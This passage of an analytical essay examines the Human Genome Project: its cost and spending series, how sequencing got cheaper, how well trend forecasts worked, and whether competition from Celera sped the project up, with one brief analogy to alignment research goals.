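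The missing regions needed different tools, not just more sequencing. In 2004 the consortium suggested using DNA from a source with only one version of each chromosome, such as a hydatidiform mole (an abnormal pregnancy whose DNA usually comes entirely from the father). Near-identical repeats are easier to tell apart when there is no second version to confuse them with. The consortium also called for ways to read much longer stretches of DNA. The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, a later group named after the tips of the chromosomes, eventually used both a single-version source and longer reads.

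*A complete human genome sequence is close* (Reardon, 2021) reported in June 2021 that the group had added 200 million bases and 115 protein-coding genes. The group published its gapless sequence in March 2022. The cells it had used contained no Y chromosome, so it sequenced a man's Y chromosome separately and published that sequence in 2023.

The small number of new genes gives some support to the HGP's decision about what to leave out. The 200 million bases are about 6.5 percent of the genome, but the 115 genes are only about half a percent of the 20,000 to 25,000 that the HGP had estimated. NHGRI had said in 2003 that the remaining gaps appeared to contain very few genes, and it was right. But about half of the gaps inside the euchromatin lay next to long duplicated stretches of DNA. Such duplications make chromosomes prone to rearrangements, some of which cause disease, so the missing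 parts had some medical relevance.

The HGP finished on time partly because its leaders largely decided which gaps were acceptable by what their tools could do. They did not set the accuracy standard that way. The error limit stayed at one in 10,000 bases from the Bermuda meeting onwards, and the centres beat it. The 95 percent minimum also limited the exemption for difficult regions, since the draft, at 90 percent, would have failed it. But if the goal had been every base of every chromosome, the project would have missed its 2005 deadline by about 18 years, assuming the work had gone no faster under the HGP than it did afterwards.

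Cheaper sequencing could speed up the HGP because the project's endpoint mainly covered DNA that the existing method could read. A machine that produced the same short reads at half the price was not much help with centromeres. A research programme that can't leave out its hardest part may gain much less from a similar fall in costs.

### The sequence and the medical benefits

The National Research Council's 1988 report recommended the sequence as a resource for research in biochemistry, physiology and medicine, and politicians and the public heard a good deal about medicine. But the eight rows in NHGRI's table of goals cover maps, sequence, sequencing capacity and cost, human variation, genes, model organisms and laboratory methods, and none is a health outcome such as a new treatment or fewer deaths from a disease.

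The HGP's record of finishing early therefore applies only to the sequence and the other items in the table, because medical benefits had no target or deadline. Researchers in an alignment programme could similarly choose a goal they can score, reach it, and still not know whether their AI systems would reliably do what people intended.

When the HGP ended, NHGRI director Francis Collins said the medical advances "promised from the project" could now speed up. The closest thing to a medical result in NHGRI's announcement is the number of known disease genes, which had risen from fewer than 100 in 1990 to more than 1,400. But researchers would have found some of those genes without the HGP, and treating a disease takes much more than finding a gene for it.

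The announcement also set goals for future genome research, including finding the inherited causes of common illnesses such as diabetes and heart disease, detecting disease earlier and making it easier to discover drugs. The only goal with a number that anybody could check later was another sequencing target, reading a person's entire genome for less than $1,000.

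## What the cost and spending series show

The HGP's planners counted on sequencing costs falling about 25-fold, so cheaper sequencing can explain why the project finished early only if costs fell by more than that. This is hard to check because NHGRI collected no consistent cost figures until 2001. Earlier figures come from plans, targets and recollections, and they don't all measure the same thing.

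### What a base cost before 2001

The table lists the main figures in the prices of the time.

| Date | Cost of a base | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 3 cents | An early guess of $100 million for the whole genome |
| 1988 | $1 to $2 | The National Research Council's estimate for a finished base |
| About 1990 | About $10 | A later history, which doesn't define the kind of base |
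| 1998 | 25 cents | The HGP's upper limit for a finished base, as a target for 2003 |
| 2000 | About 11 cents | Average for the draft: $300 million for roughly 2.7 billion bases |
| November 2002 | Under 9 cents | The HGP's reported cost of a finished base at the time |
| April 2003 | About 16 cents | Average for the finished sequence: $450 million for 2.85 billion bases |

The totals behind the 1985, 2000 and 2003 figures come from *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. The $10 figure comes from *The emergence and diffusion of DNA microarray technology*, a history of chips that test for many genes at once.

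The two figures for the years around 1990, $10 a base and $1 to $2 a base, can both be right. At $10 a base, the Council's skilled worker, who cost $100,000 a year, would produce only 10,000 bases a year instead of 50,000 to 100,000. Nobody had kept up the Council's faster rate for long, so $10 may be closer to what sequencing usually cost, and $1 to $2 closer to what a very good laboratory could achieve.

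*Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* gives the cost of the whole finished sequence as less than nine cents a base, but that was the going rate near the end, after most of the work had been done at higher prices. At nine cents a base, 2.85 billion bases would cost $257 million, well short of NHGRI's $450 million, which works out to about 16 cents a base. Even 16 cents may be too low as an average, because it comes from counting finishing at half the cost of the draft, and the two probably cost about the same.

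*Unsung Contributors* also claims that the cost fell by at least five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. That would require a starting cost of at least $9,000 a base. With a starting cost of $10, the fall was about 110-fold, and with one of $1 to $2, it was 11-fold to 22-fold. Output did rise by roughly five orders of magnitude. In 2003 Francis Collins of NHGRI and two other managers recalled that the best-equipped laboratories of the mid-1980s produced about 1,000 bases a day. By January 2000, the HGP's 20 centres together were producing 1,000 a second, 86,400 times as many. Costs did eventually fall 100,000-fold too, but that took from 2001 until about 2014.

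The HGP's sequencing costs fell about as far as its plan implied. If a base cost $1 to $2 at first and the same money later paid for 25 times as much work, a base would end up costing 4 to 8 cents in 1988 money. The HGP was paying nine cents a base in 2002, which was worth about six cents in 1988 money because consumer prices had risen by about half.

The fall in sequencing costs doesn't explain by itself why the HGP finished early, because the original schedule already depended on a large fall. This holds whatever a base cost in 1990. If the true starting price was $10, costs fell much faster than planned, but they also started higher than the plan assumed. The HGP did beat its 1998 target of 25 cents per base by a wide margin, which may have helped it in its last few years.

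### The record from 2001 onwards

NHGRI's sequencing centres filed their first formal cost reports in October 2001. The resulting series gives the cost of sequencing a million raw bases, which a machine has read once but nobody has yet assembled. It counts only bases with at most a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. The last column below gives the halving time, or how long the cost takes to fall by half, based on the change since the previous row.

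| Date | Cost of a million raw bases | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $5,292 | |
| March 2003 | $2,986 | 22 months |
| October 2007 | $397 | 19 months |
| October 2008 | $3.81 | Under 2 months |
| October 2015 | $0.014 | 10 months |
| May 2022 | $0.006 | About 5 years |

If a cost falls from *C*₀ to *C*₁ in *t* months, the halving time is *t* × ln 2 / ln(*C*₀/*C*₁). For the last 18 months of the HGP that is 18 × 0.693 / 0.572, or about 22 months, so the cost didn't halve in that time. The graph on NHGRI's website compares the series with Moore's law, the trend for computing power to double every two years. Over those 18 months, sequencing improved only slightly faster than that.

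The graph is famous for a steep drop that begins in January 2008, when NHGRI's centres switched from Sanger's method to a new generation of machines that read huge numbers of fragments at once. The cost of a raw base fell about 100-fold in the year to October 2008. This drop can't explain the HGP's success, because it began almost five years after the project ended.

The sharp drop in cost per base also overstates the improvement. The new machines produced reads of only 75 to 150 bases, compared with 500 to 600 before, so NHGRI assumed that a genome needed 30-fold coverage instead of sixfold. Its estimate of the cost of sequencing a human-sized genome fell 21-fold that year, from $7.1 million to about $343,000. That estimate also assumes that a computer can match the short reads to a finished human genome, which the HGP had already supplied.

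The series leaves out many of the costs of a genome project. NHGRI excludes quality control, the development of new technology and software, the management of individual projects, computing equipment, and all analysis after the first processing of the data, including assembly. It also excludes mapping and finishing. These exclusions can make a large difference. The dog genome, which is about the size of the human one, cost about $30 million, but the series gives a cost of about $16 million for a genome of that size in April 2005, the year the dog sequence came out.

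NHGRI also changed its accounting rules in 2004. *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* explains that centres at first reported "fully loaded" costs, which included some technology and software development. From 2004, NHGRI used "production only" costs. The cost of a raw base almost halved between October 2003 and April 2004, and some of that drop may come from the new rules.

Raw reads accounted for less than half the price of a finished base. In September 2002 a raw base cost about a third of a cent, so the reads for one finished base cost about 2 cents at sixfold coverage. Two months later, a finished base cost nearly 9 cents. If these figures cover comparable costs, free reads would have cut that price by less than a quarter at sixfold coverage and by almost two-fifths at tenfold. The rest of the money went on work such as preparing clones, closing gaps and resolving repeats, which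 cheaper reads did little to speed up.

### How much came from spending

NHGRI's annual spending on sequencing also rose greatly as the project went on. The totals below are sums of the figures for individual centres in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*. They are not adjusted for inflation and exclude money from the Department of Energy and other countries.

| Year | NHGRI sequencing budget | Centres funded | Share of the three centres that became the largest |
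|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $23.3 million | 8 | 51% |
| 1997 | $42.5 million | 8 | 52% |
| 1998 | $71.1 million | 10 | 65% |
| 1999 | $130.0 million | 7 | 83% |
| 2000 | $150.2 million | 12 | 87% |
| 2001 | $190.3 million | 12 | 81% |
| 2002 | $193.6 million | 10 | 87% |
| 2003 | $164.4 million | 8 | 96% |

The chapter itself gives a slightly higher total for 2002, $199.3 million. By either figure, the annual budget grew more than eightfold in six years, and the largest increase came in 1999, the year after Celera appeared.

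Output is spending divided by unit cost. If spending doubles while unit cost halves, output quadruples, and each change accounts for half of the growth. When the two changes differ in size, their shares are proportional to the logarithms of the factors by which spending rose and unit cost fell.

The effect of cheaper reads on output is easiest to work out for the end of the project, when NHGRI was recording both output and cost. Its centres read 16.1 billion raw bases in the half-year to March 2002 and 23.0 billion in the half-year to March 2003, an increase of 43 percent. Over the same year the cost per million bases fell from $3,899 to $2,986, which would have raised output by 31 percent at constant spending. Multiplying output by cost suggests that spending on reads rose by about 10 percent. Cheaper reads therefore account for about three-quarters of the growth in that last year.

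The years before 2001 matter more because the HGP produced its draft then, but no comparable series covers them. The table below gives a rough estimate based on the budget increase from $23.3 million to $199.3 million, four possible costs for a finished base in 1996, and an assumed cost of nine cents in 2002.

| Cost of a finished base in 1996 | Fall in cost by 2002 | Implied growth in output | Share due to spending |
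|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 22-fold | 190-fold | 41% |
| $1.00 | 11-fold | 95-fold | 47% |
| $0.50 | 5.6-fold | 48-fold | 56% |
| $0.25 | 2.8-fold | 24-fold | 68% |

The public databases held 84.4 million finished human bases in February 1998. Even if laboratories had produced all of these in 1996 and 1997, they would have averaged only 42 million a year. The HGP's capacity in November 2002 was 1,400 million a year, 33 times as large. Output was rising quickly, so it was probably below 42 million in 1996, and growth from that year was probably more than 33-fold. The two middle rows therefore look the most plausible, and in both of them spending accounts for about half of the growth.

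The figure of one half is still approximate. By 2002 the centres were also sequencing other species, and spending and cost weren't independent, because part of the extra money paid for larger centres that could work more cheaply. But it is hard to find a reasonable starting price at which falling costs would account for nearly all of the increase in output. If the budget had stayed at its 1996 level, output in 2002 would have been at best about an eighth of what it was.

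Money alone could not have produced the draft much sooner. Collins and his fellow managers had learned that centres nearly always failed when they tried to raise output more than two- or threefold in a year. In February 1999 they asked for a tenfold increase within months, and the centres achieved it. According to the managers, the necessary tools had all arrived by then, including automation, better software and better machines. At its January 2000 rate, the HGP could read three billion raw bases in about five weeks.

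### How sequencing became cheaper

The basic chemistry of Sanger's method stayed the same throughout the HGP. The gains came from improving the steps around it, and whenever a centre sped up one step, another tended to become the bottleneck.

The work began with preparing the DNA. Every read needs its own purified sample, and a genome project needs tens of millions of reads, far too many to prepare by hand. Centres brought in robots and redesigned the preparation so that fewer people had to handle the samples. They also built databases to track samples, since a mix-up could ruin a whole plate of reads.

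Better enzymes and dyes came next. An enzyme that accepts all four altered bases about equally well produces a more even signal, and brighter dyes make it easier to detect. With both, fewer reads failed and each read gave more usable bases, so a centre got more sequence from each sample.

Capillary machines replaced slab gels. With a slab, a technician had to pour the gel between two glass plates, let it set and load the samples side by side, and neighbouring lanes could drift into each other. A capillary machine keeps each sample in a separate tube, and it fills the tubes and loads the samples itself, so it can run for long periods with little attention. The machines that the centres received in 1999 had just gone into production and performed poorly under heavy use for the first few months. Capillary machines eventually produced the great majority of the HGP's data.

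The sequencing machines recorded a series of coloured peaks. Software called Phred took over identifying the base for each peak, so people could spend their time on the bases with low quality scores. The centres settled on reads of about 500 bases, well below the machines' maximum, because shorter reads gave better value for money.

The last improvement was scale. By 2003 three centres received almost all of NHGRI's sequencing budget, and a large centre could spread the cost of its robots, software and engineers over many more reads. *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* attributes most of the long-run fall in costs to better machines, but it also describes significant savings from scale, better sample preparation and more careful use of chemicals.

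Combining these improvements was difficult because changing one step of a running production line can stop the whole line. The geneticist Richard Myers recalled that a group from the project visited a Motorola phone factory in Illinois to see how an assembly line worked. They learned to check quality at each of 30 or 40 steps and to stop the line when a check failed, the sort of work Myers called "pretty boring in some ways".

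### Whether the project built its own tools

The HGP's managers could have waited for better machines if costs would have fallen just as fast without the project, but waiting would have gained them much less if the project's own work brought costs down. The history of the technology grants suggests that the project built a substantial part of its own tools, though it relied on companies to turn them into products.

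Jeffery Schloss, who led NHGRI's later programme for cheaper sequencing, gives the fullest account in *Genome Technology Development Grants for the Human Genome Project and Beyond*. The HGP's first plan made better technology one of its seven goals. NIH's usual reviewers had a low opinion of such work, and some thought laboratories could do it on the side, so NIH set up a separate review panel for genome proposals. Between 1988 and 1995, its technology programmes funded 68 investigators, 28 of whom had never had an NIH research grant. Many came from physics, chemistry and engineering.

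Just before the centres scaled up, NHGRI concentrated on the method they already used. In late 1994 and again in 1995, it asked for proposals to make Sanger sequencing faster and cheaper through automation, smaller equipment and better chemicals. Public money also helped bring capillaries into sequencing. Companies then built and sold the machines, and the centres, which were early and demanding customers, told them what went wrong. The size of NHGRI's sequencing budget also gave those companies a reason to invest.

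Schloss concludes that the innovations of most direct benefit to the HGP were "evolutionary in nature", meaning that the project finished with improved versions of a method from 1977. The revolutionary innovations mostly came after the project ended. Schloss also recognizes how much sequencing has changed, having co-authored *DNA sequencing at 40* (Shendure, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2017), which looks back on several technological revolutions in the field.

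Grants for new methods took a long time to lead to commercial machines. Two researchers had the idea for nanopore sequencing, which reads a DNA strand as it passes through a tiny hole, in 1989. NHGRI funded them in 1995 and they published a proof of principle in 1996, but the first nanopore sequencer didn't go on sale until 2015. Stephen Quake's 1997 grant for reading single molecules led to a commercial machine in 2008. In 1998 the project's planners thought that novel technologies might need another 5 to 10 years, according to an archived page from DOE, the US Department of Energy, and the sharp fall in sequencing costs came almost ten years later.

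After the HGP, NHGRI made lower costs a goal in itself. Its $1,000 Genome Program ran from 2004 to 2014 and aimed to cut costs 100-fold in five years and another 100-fold in the next five. In the cost series, sequencing a human-sized genome cost $20.4 million in April 2004 and $155,000 five years later, a 130-fold fall that met the first target on time. The cost met the second target a little over a year late, reaching $1,363 in July 2015.

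Schloss, who ran the programme, says that it helped to fund versions of nearly all the sequencing technologies now on the market. But the companies also had their own investors, and Solexa, whose machines soon dominated NHGRI's centres, began in 1998, well before the programme did. So meeting the targets doesn't show how much of the fall in costs the grants caused. It does show that a funder could set very ambitious cost targets in this field and see them roughly met, which would have been difficult to predict from costs during the HGP.

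### How well past costs predict future ones

Economists have two simple rules for forecasting the cost of a technology. In the first, cost falls by a constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law. In the second, called an experience curve, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative output doubles. If *x* is cumulative output, cost is *a* × *x*^(−*b*), and each doubling of *x* reduces it by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*). NHGRI's managers expected something like an experience curve, since a second genome should be easier to sequence than the first.

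Under the first rule, a project gets cheaper tools just by starting later, while under the second, someone has to produce the tools for their cost to fall. Past data often don't distinguish the rules, because if output grows by a steady percentage each year, both predict the same steady fall in cost. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2018) tested forecasts for 51 products and technologies and gave this explanation for why the two methods often give similar results.

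Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how far off such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning it follows a trend but also takes a random step each period, and the random steps add up. For 53 technologies, they made forecasts from past dates and compared them with what happened next. The errors grew as the forecasts reached further ahead, much as the model predicted. In the model's simplest version, the variance of the error is *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*), where *K* is the typical size of a random step, *τ* is the number of periods ahead, and *m* is the number of past periods used to estimate the trend. The second term reflects uncertainty in the estimated trend and is larger when the record is shorter.

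When the HGP ended, the NHGRI series covered only three half-year steps. Someone who extended its 22-month halving time from March 2003 would have predicted a cost of about $520 per million bases in October 2007, reasonably close to the actual $397. For October 2008, the same method gives $355, more than 90 times the actual cost of $3.81. Under the simple formula, the typical error for a forecast that far ahead is about a factor of two.

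An experience curve does no better. For each doubling of the NHGRI centres' cumulative output since 2001, costs fell by 23 percent up to March 2003, by 50 percent between then and October 2007, and by 84 percent in the following year. The first figure is probably too low because it leaves out what the centres produced before 2001, but that can't explain the jump in the last one. The centres had switched to a different technology, and their experience with the old one was little help in predicting what the new one would cost.

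Trend forecasts of sequencing costs worked reasonably well while people kept improving the same machines, a period that includes the HGP's final years. They failed when a new method arrived and costs fell faster than forecast. But a project that needed this faster drop to finish would have had to wait until 2008, three years after the HGP's original deadline.

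## What the comparison with Celera shows about competition

Part of the usual explanation for the HGP's early finish is that it had a rival. Celera appeared suddenly, in May 1998, so we can compare what the HGP's leaders were planning before then with what they did afterwards. This is a poor natural experiment, though, because no second HGP carried on without a rival, and better machines arrived at about the same time.

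### What Celera proposed

In January 1998 Applied Biosystems, a leading maker of sequencing machines, finished developing a much faster model. According to *Managing "Big Science"* (Lambright 2002), a study of how the HGP was run, the company believed the new machine could ensure that the HGP met its 2005 deadline. The company could earn money by selling machines to the public laboratories, and more by producing and selling genome data itself. Its president, Michael Hunkapiller, partnered with Craig Venter, a former NIH scientist who ran the non-profit laboratory The Institute for Genomic Research (TIGR). Perkin-Elmer, the parent company of Applied Biosystems, funded the venture.

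On 9 May 1998, the partners announced that their new company would sequence the human genome in three years with the whole-genome shotgun method. Lambright gives the planned cost as $300 million. *Random Shotgun Fire*, Goodman's 1998 editorial in Genome Research, gives roughly $200 million, and Smaglik's *Privatizing the Human Genome?* reported a range of $150 million to $300 million.

Goodman also reports that the company planned to release sequence every three months, patent between 100 and 300 interesting "gene systems", and sell a database with tools for analysing it. As the HGP's managers remember it in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project*, the company meant to sell the sequence and bypass the public databases. But Venter told a House subcommittee in June 1998 that he planned to make the sequence available, as Seachrist reported for the news service BioWorld. The two accounts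 are compatible if the company gave away plain sequence and charged for the database built on it, but it was still working out the terms of release that summer.

At the hearing where NHGRI testified, the subcommittee's chairman repeated the claim that Celera would sequence the genome for a tenth of what the HGP would cost. The claim compared the price of one sequence with the budget for everything the HGP did. Goodman put the cost of the HGP's remaining sequencing phase at about $1 billion. Measured against that figure, the promised saving was 70 to 80 percent rather than 90 percent, and Celera's sequence would have more gaps.

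The HGP's draft was its closest equivalent to Celera's product, and it cost $300 million, the top of the range for Celera's plan. The HGP had paid for its maps separately, but Celera used them too.

### The argument over the method

The dispute over whole-genome shotgun sequencing was several years old by then. In 1994 TIGR asked NIH to help pay for sequencing a bacterium this way. NIH declined because it thought the method would not work well, but Venter's team went ahead and finished the sequence in 13 months. Most researchers still doubted that the method would work on anything much more complex. James Weber, a geneticist in Wisconsin, recommended it for the human genome at the Bermuda meeting in February 1996. Venter was in the room but said nothing. The other participants "trounced" Weber, as an associate of his told Lambright, and predicted a "Swiss cheese genome".

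In *Human Whole-Genome Shotgun Sequencing* (1997), Weber and the computer scientist Eugene Myers proposed bridging the repeats with paired reads, as Celera later did, and argued that sequencing would be faster and cheaper without a map. Phil Green, who wrote the Phred software, replied in the same journal with *Against a Whole-Genome Shotgun*. He thought repeats would cause far more trouble across a whole genome than within a single clone. The clone-based method also let many laboratories share the work and kept each mistake local, whereas a whole-genome assembly might fail after most of the money had been spent.

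Green quantified this at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory days after the May 1998 announcement. According to Goodman, Green expected the method to fail often at repeats longer than 5,000 to 10,000 bases and to produce unbroken stretches averaging only 40,000 to 50,000 bases. Some pieces would be too short to place in the genome, and genes spread over several hundred thousand bases would almost certainly come out in fragments.

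Francis Collins, who directed NHGRI, told Congress in June that the company's product would probably contain tens of thousands of gaps. That was a fair warning, but the HGP's own draft had nearly 148,000 gaps. Goodman pointed out that nobody had hard evidence at the time, because nobody had tried the method on a genome full of repeats.

The first real test was the fruit fly, which Celera sequenced in four months in 1999 with the help of Gerry Rubin, who had been leading the publicly funded fruit fly work at Berkeley. The fruit fly genome is much smaller than the human genome and has fewer repeats, so this didn't prove Green wrong about human DNA, but it made Celera much harder to dismiss.

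### How the public project responded

The HGP's leaders happened to be meeting at Cold Spring Harbor that same week. Lambright describes the attendees as angry and afraid that Congress would stop funding the project. The New York Times had suggested that the public project might now have to settle for sequencing the mouse. James Watson, the HGP's first director, compared Venter's move to Hitler's invasion of Poland and asked Collins whether he would be a Churchill or a Chamberlain.

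Over the summer, each of NHGRI's centres chose a region of the genome, sequenced it by both strategies and compared the results. The trial helped to settle whether a draft was worth having, as biologists who tried the draft-quality sequence found it fairly useful, though less so than the finished sequence they had been promised. It couldn't settle the argument between Weber and Green, because the difficulty with repeats comes from copies elsewhere in the genome, outside the region being sequenced. The centres concluded that they could go much faster if they produced a draft first, and nearly everyone agreed on condition that the HGP still produced the finished sequence.

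The deadlines then moved twice in less than a year.

| Date | Draft due | Finished sequence due | Reason the HGP's leaders gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1998 | None planned | 2005, or sooner if possible | Advice from a planning meeting in May |
| September 1998 | 2001 | End of 2003 | A year and a half of planning |
| March 1999 | Spring 2000 | 2003 at the latest | Results of the pilot projects |

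The way the HGP worked also changed. Collins concentrated the money on a few large centres and expected them to share their work almost as they did it. PhD students had done some of the sequencing and found it tedious, but the centres now hired technicians and ran in shifts. Washington University's centre in St. Louis employed 200 people and operated 19 hours a day. Sydney Brenner, a British biologist, said that the managed project had become "a bit like Stalinist Russia".

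The two sides tried to reach a truce. In December 1999 they met to discuss merging their data, but Celera wanted exclusive commercial rights to the combined data for up to five years, and Collins thought six to twelve months was enough. In March 2000 the Wellcome Trust released a confidential letter from Collins's side about the disagreement, which embarrassed Collins and gave Celera an excuse to denounce its rival. On 26 June 2000 Collins and Venter stood beside President Clinton at the White House and announced their drafts together, making the race officially a tie.

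### Whether Celera sped the project up

The timing of the first schedule change is good evidence that competition from Celera prompted it. NHGRI and its advisers had been holding planning workshops for a year when Celera appeared, and in mid-June 1998 they still recommended finishing in 2005. By September they had settled on 2003. NHGRI's *Genome Project Leaders Announce Intent to Finish Sequencing the Human Genome* (1998) presented the new date as the outcome of that planning. But most of the planning was done by June, and the other events of those months were Celera's announcement, the summer trial and a congressional hearing on whether the public project was still needed.

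The draft is even harder to explain without competition from Celera. It wasn't among the goals in Collins's June testimony, and when the HGP added it, the draft was due in the same year as Celera's sequence. In *Human Genome Project Deadline Moves Up Two Years, to 2003*, Smaglik described the new plan as a response to Celera. The HGP then moved the draft up to spring 2000. In March 1999, Celera expected to finish at the end of 2001, according to California Healthline's *Human Genome*, so the public draft would come out more than a year earlier.

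There is some evidence for the leaders' explanation of that second change, though. According to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project*, the pilots had finished 260 million bases and brought the cost down to between 20 and 30 cents a base. Progress Educational Trust's *Human genome project ahead of schedule* reported at the time that the leaders credited the pilots and that some researchers also credited the race.

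The case against a large effect is that much of the acceleration was already under way before Celera appeared. When NIH launched the pilots in April 1996, it planned to scale up if they succeeded and to sequence the whole genome by 2005, as BioCentury's *National Center for Human Genome Research other research news* (1996) reported. Collins met the directors of the leading centres in December 1997 to discuss reorganising the project to go faster. NHGRI published its first call for scale-up applications in January 1998, four months before Celera was announced, and its staff had been working out how to free up money for a large expansion in 1999.

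Goodman reports that the Wellcome Trust, too, had long been discussing an increase in its funding for human sequencing and had approved it before Venter's announcement. Celera affected only when the trust made the increase public, which it did within days of that announcement, saying that it would double its funding.

NHGRI's sequencing budget followed a similar pattern. It grew most in 1999, but yearly growth rates calculated from the figures in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve* show that it was already rising fast before Celera.

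| Year | NHGRI sequencing budget | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | $23.3 million | |
| 1997 | $42.5 million | 82% |
| 1998 | $71.1 million | 67% |
| 1999 | $130.0 million | 83% |
| 2000 | $150.2 million | 16% |

From 1996 to 1998 the budget grew by an average of 75 percent a year. Another year at that rate would have brought it to $124 million in 1999, only $6 million less than NHGRI actually had. Celera may still have increased the funding, since budgets seldom keep growing by 75 percent a year, and Lambright says that Harold Varmus, the director of NIH, found tens of millions of extra dollars for the sequencing centres after Celera appeared. But anyone who credits Celera with the 1999 increase has to explain why the increase two years earlier was just as steep.

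The new machines further complicate the comparison. Celera began sequencing human DNA in September 1999. The HGP produced more than 60 percent of its draft in the six months before June 2000, according to NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000). Two organisations with different methods, funders and management did most of their work in the same few months, soon after the same company had begun delivering the same kind of machine, as one would expect if the machines determined the speed of the work. Tony White, who ran Perkin-Elmer, said of the announcement that "we set off an arms race and we were in the arms business". His company stood to gain whoever won, but it could have sold the machines to the HGP without starting Celera, and had expected to.

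### What the rivalry probably changed

Celera most clearly affected the order in which the HGP did its work. According to Lambright, when John Sulston and Robert Waterston asked in 1994 to start on human DNA early, they told Collins that the technology was good enough and money was the only obstacle. The result might be 99.9 percent accurate instead of 99.99 percent, but they thought that was acceptable. Sequencing experts at a meeting backed them, but Collins wasn't ready for such a large change, and many HGP participants opposed it.

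The draft that the HGP announced in June 2000 had an average accuracy of 99.9 percent. In effect, the HGP's leaders had in 1998 adopted a version of the proposal they turned down in 1994. It had become more practical because sequencing was cheaper and the pilots had shown which centres could deliver. The old objection, that a hurried sequence would fall short of what the project had promised, still held, but waiting now carried the risk that a private company would get there first and control access to the results.

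So it seems likely that without Celera the HGP would still have expanded in 1999, with roughly the same money and machines, and would have gone straight for finished sequence, perhaps with no draft. It is much less clear when it would have finished. The HGP ended about two and a half years before its 2005 deadline, so the rivalry saved at most that much time if the project would otherwise have run to the deadline. It probably would have finished earlier anyway, because costs were falling, the expansion was planned, and Applied Biosystems thought its machine made 2005 safe. It is plausible that the rivalry brought the finished sequence forward by a year or so, but nobody can rule out that it saved no time.

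There was also a real chance that competition would slow or end the project. Members of Congress asked whether to cut the federal programme now that a company was offering to do the work. Maynard Olson, who ran the HGP's centre in Seattle, told them that so far there was only a press release. If they had believed the company and cut the budget, the HGP would be an example of a public project ended by a rival, and Celera would have lacked much of the public data it later used.

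### What the participants remember

The people involved disagree about nearly all of this. On 8 May 1998, the day before the announcement, Venter and Hunkapiller met Varmus and then went to Dulles airport to catch Collins. Venter told Lambright that he had stressed cooperation and that Varmus, at least, was intrigued. Collins remembered that he and Varmus were united, and that Venter wanted cooperation only on his own terms. Five weeks later Collins told Congress that nobody should see the two efforts as a race.

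The NIH managers blame the press for the idea of a competition, but they say in *Unsung Contributors* that the company's announcement caught the public project "off guard" and led to the summer trial and the revised plan. They also had to rewrite their call for applications. These changes are hard to explain if the rivalry existed mainly in the newspapers. Lambright lists competition among five causes of the HGP's success and thinks Collins's decision in 1998 was to compete with Venter. But he ranks leadership first, and he was writing a study of management for an endowment that publishes such studies.

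The NIH managers' memories are also unreliable on simpler matters. Besides misdating the drafts, they wrongly say that the HGP's laboratories switched to whole-genome shotgun sequencing in the production phase. NHGRI's March 1999 announcement describes sequencing mapped segments, and its June 2000 announcement contrasts Celera's method with the HGP's "hierarchical shotgun", which used clones of known position. The managers also say that 22.8 million bases made up about 5 percent of the genome. They may have mixed up two counts, because Collins reported almost 150 million finished bases in June 1998, which is about 5 percent.

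The mistake about the method matters for competition because a rival can show others a better way of working. This hardly happened in the race for the human genome. The HGP kept its own method to the end and adopted parts of Celera's afterwards, in a mixed strategy for sequencing the mouse genome.

Even people who were there misjudged how much the episode would matter. Goodman ended her editorial by predicting that hardly anyone would remember it.

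### How far Celera's sequence was its own

Comparing Celera with the HGP is less informative because the two projects weren't independent. Celera had planned tenfold coverage, which would leave only about 140,000 bases unread if the reads fell at random, but its own reads provided about half that coverage. It made up much of the difference with the HGP's data. *Biotechnology company claims to have 97% of human genes on its database* (Josefson, 2000) reported that Celera had 90 percent of the genome, 81 percent from its own sequencing and 9 percent from public data. *The Celera paper* (Weitzman) gives Celera's own output as 14.8 billion bases, produced in nine months with 300 machines. The HGP had 22.1 billion raw bases by June 2000, about 50 percent more.

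Celera's use of the public data led to a bitter dispute. Its researchers cut the HGP's assembled sequence into pieces about as long as ordinary reads and fed them to the assembly program along with their own reads. In *On the sequencing of the human genome* (2002), Waterston, Sulston and Eric Lander, who directed the Whitehead Institute's sequencing centre, objected that these pieces weren't like real shotgun data. Random reads leave gaps, but Celera had cut the pieces at regular intervals, each overlapping the next by half, so they covered the original sequence evenly. A program could therefore largely reassemble the HGP's sequence just by following the overlaps. The three showed this with the finished sequence of chromosome 22 and concluded that Celera's paper did not test the whole-genome shotgun method.

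In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* (2002), Myers and colleagues replied that cutting up the public sequence had thrown away the information about where the pieces belonged, and that Celera's paired reads had put them in order. They also pointed to the mouse genome, which Celera had assembled from shotgun data.

Celera's researchers later published an assembly of the human genome made from the company's reads alone. *Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (2004) reports that 97 percent of this assembly was in the same order and orientation as the HGP's nearly finished sequence. The early versions all covered about the same amount of the genome. Celera's had more of the pieces in the right order, while the HGP's draft was better at identical or nearly identical repeats.

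Xinwei She and colleagues looked at those repeats more closely in *Shotgun sequence assembly and recent segmental duplications within the human genome* (2004). They found that the whole-genome shotgun method did not properly resolve duplicated stretches longer than 15,000 bases and more than 97 percent identical, and that genes inside them could go missing. The sceptics of 1997 had therefore correctly predicted which parts of human DNA the method would get wrong, although it did not fail overall as they had expected.

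Celera had the HGP's map and its daily releases of sequence, and nobody knows how long its work would have taken, or what it would have cost, without them. This weakens the claim that a private company did in three years what took the government thirteen, but not the claim that Celera put pressure on the HGP, since the threat only had to be believed to have that effect.

### What the rivalry cost

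The most obvious cost was duplication. If Celera spent about what it had planned, $200 million to $300 million went to a second draft of a genome that the HGP was already sequencing. Some of that money paid for useful things, such as practice with a method that later became standard. But the second draft itself gave biologists little that the public sequence didn't soon provide.

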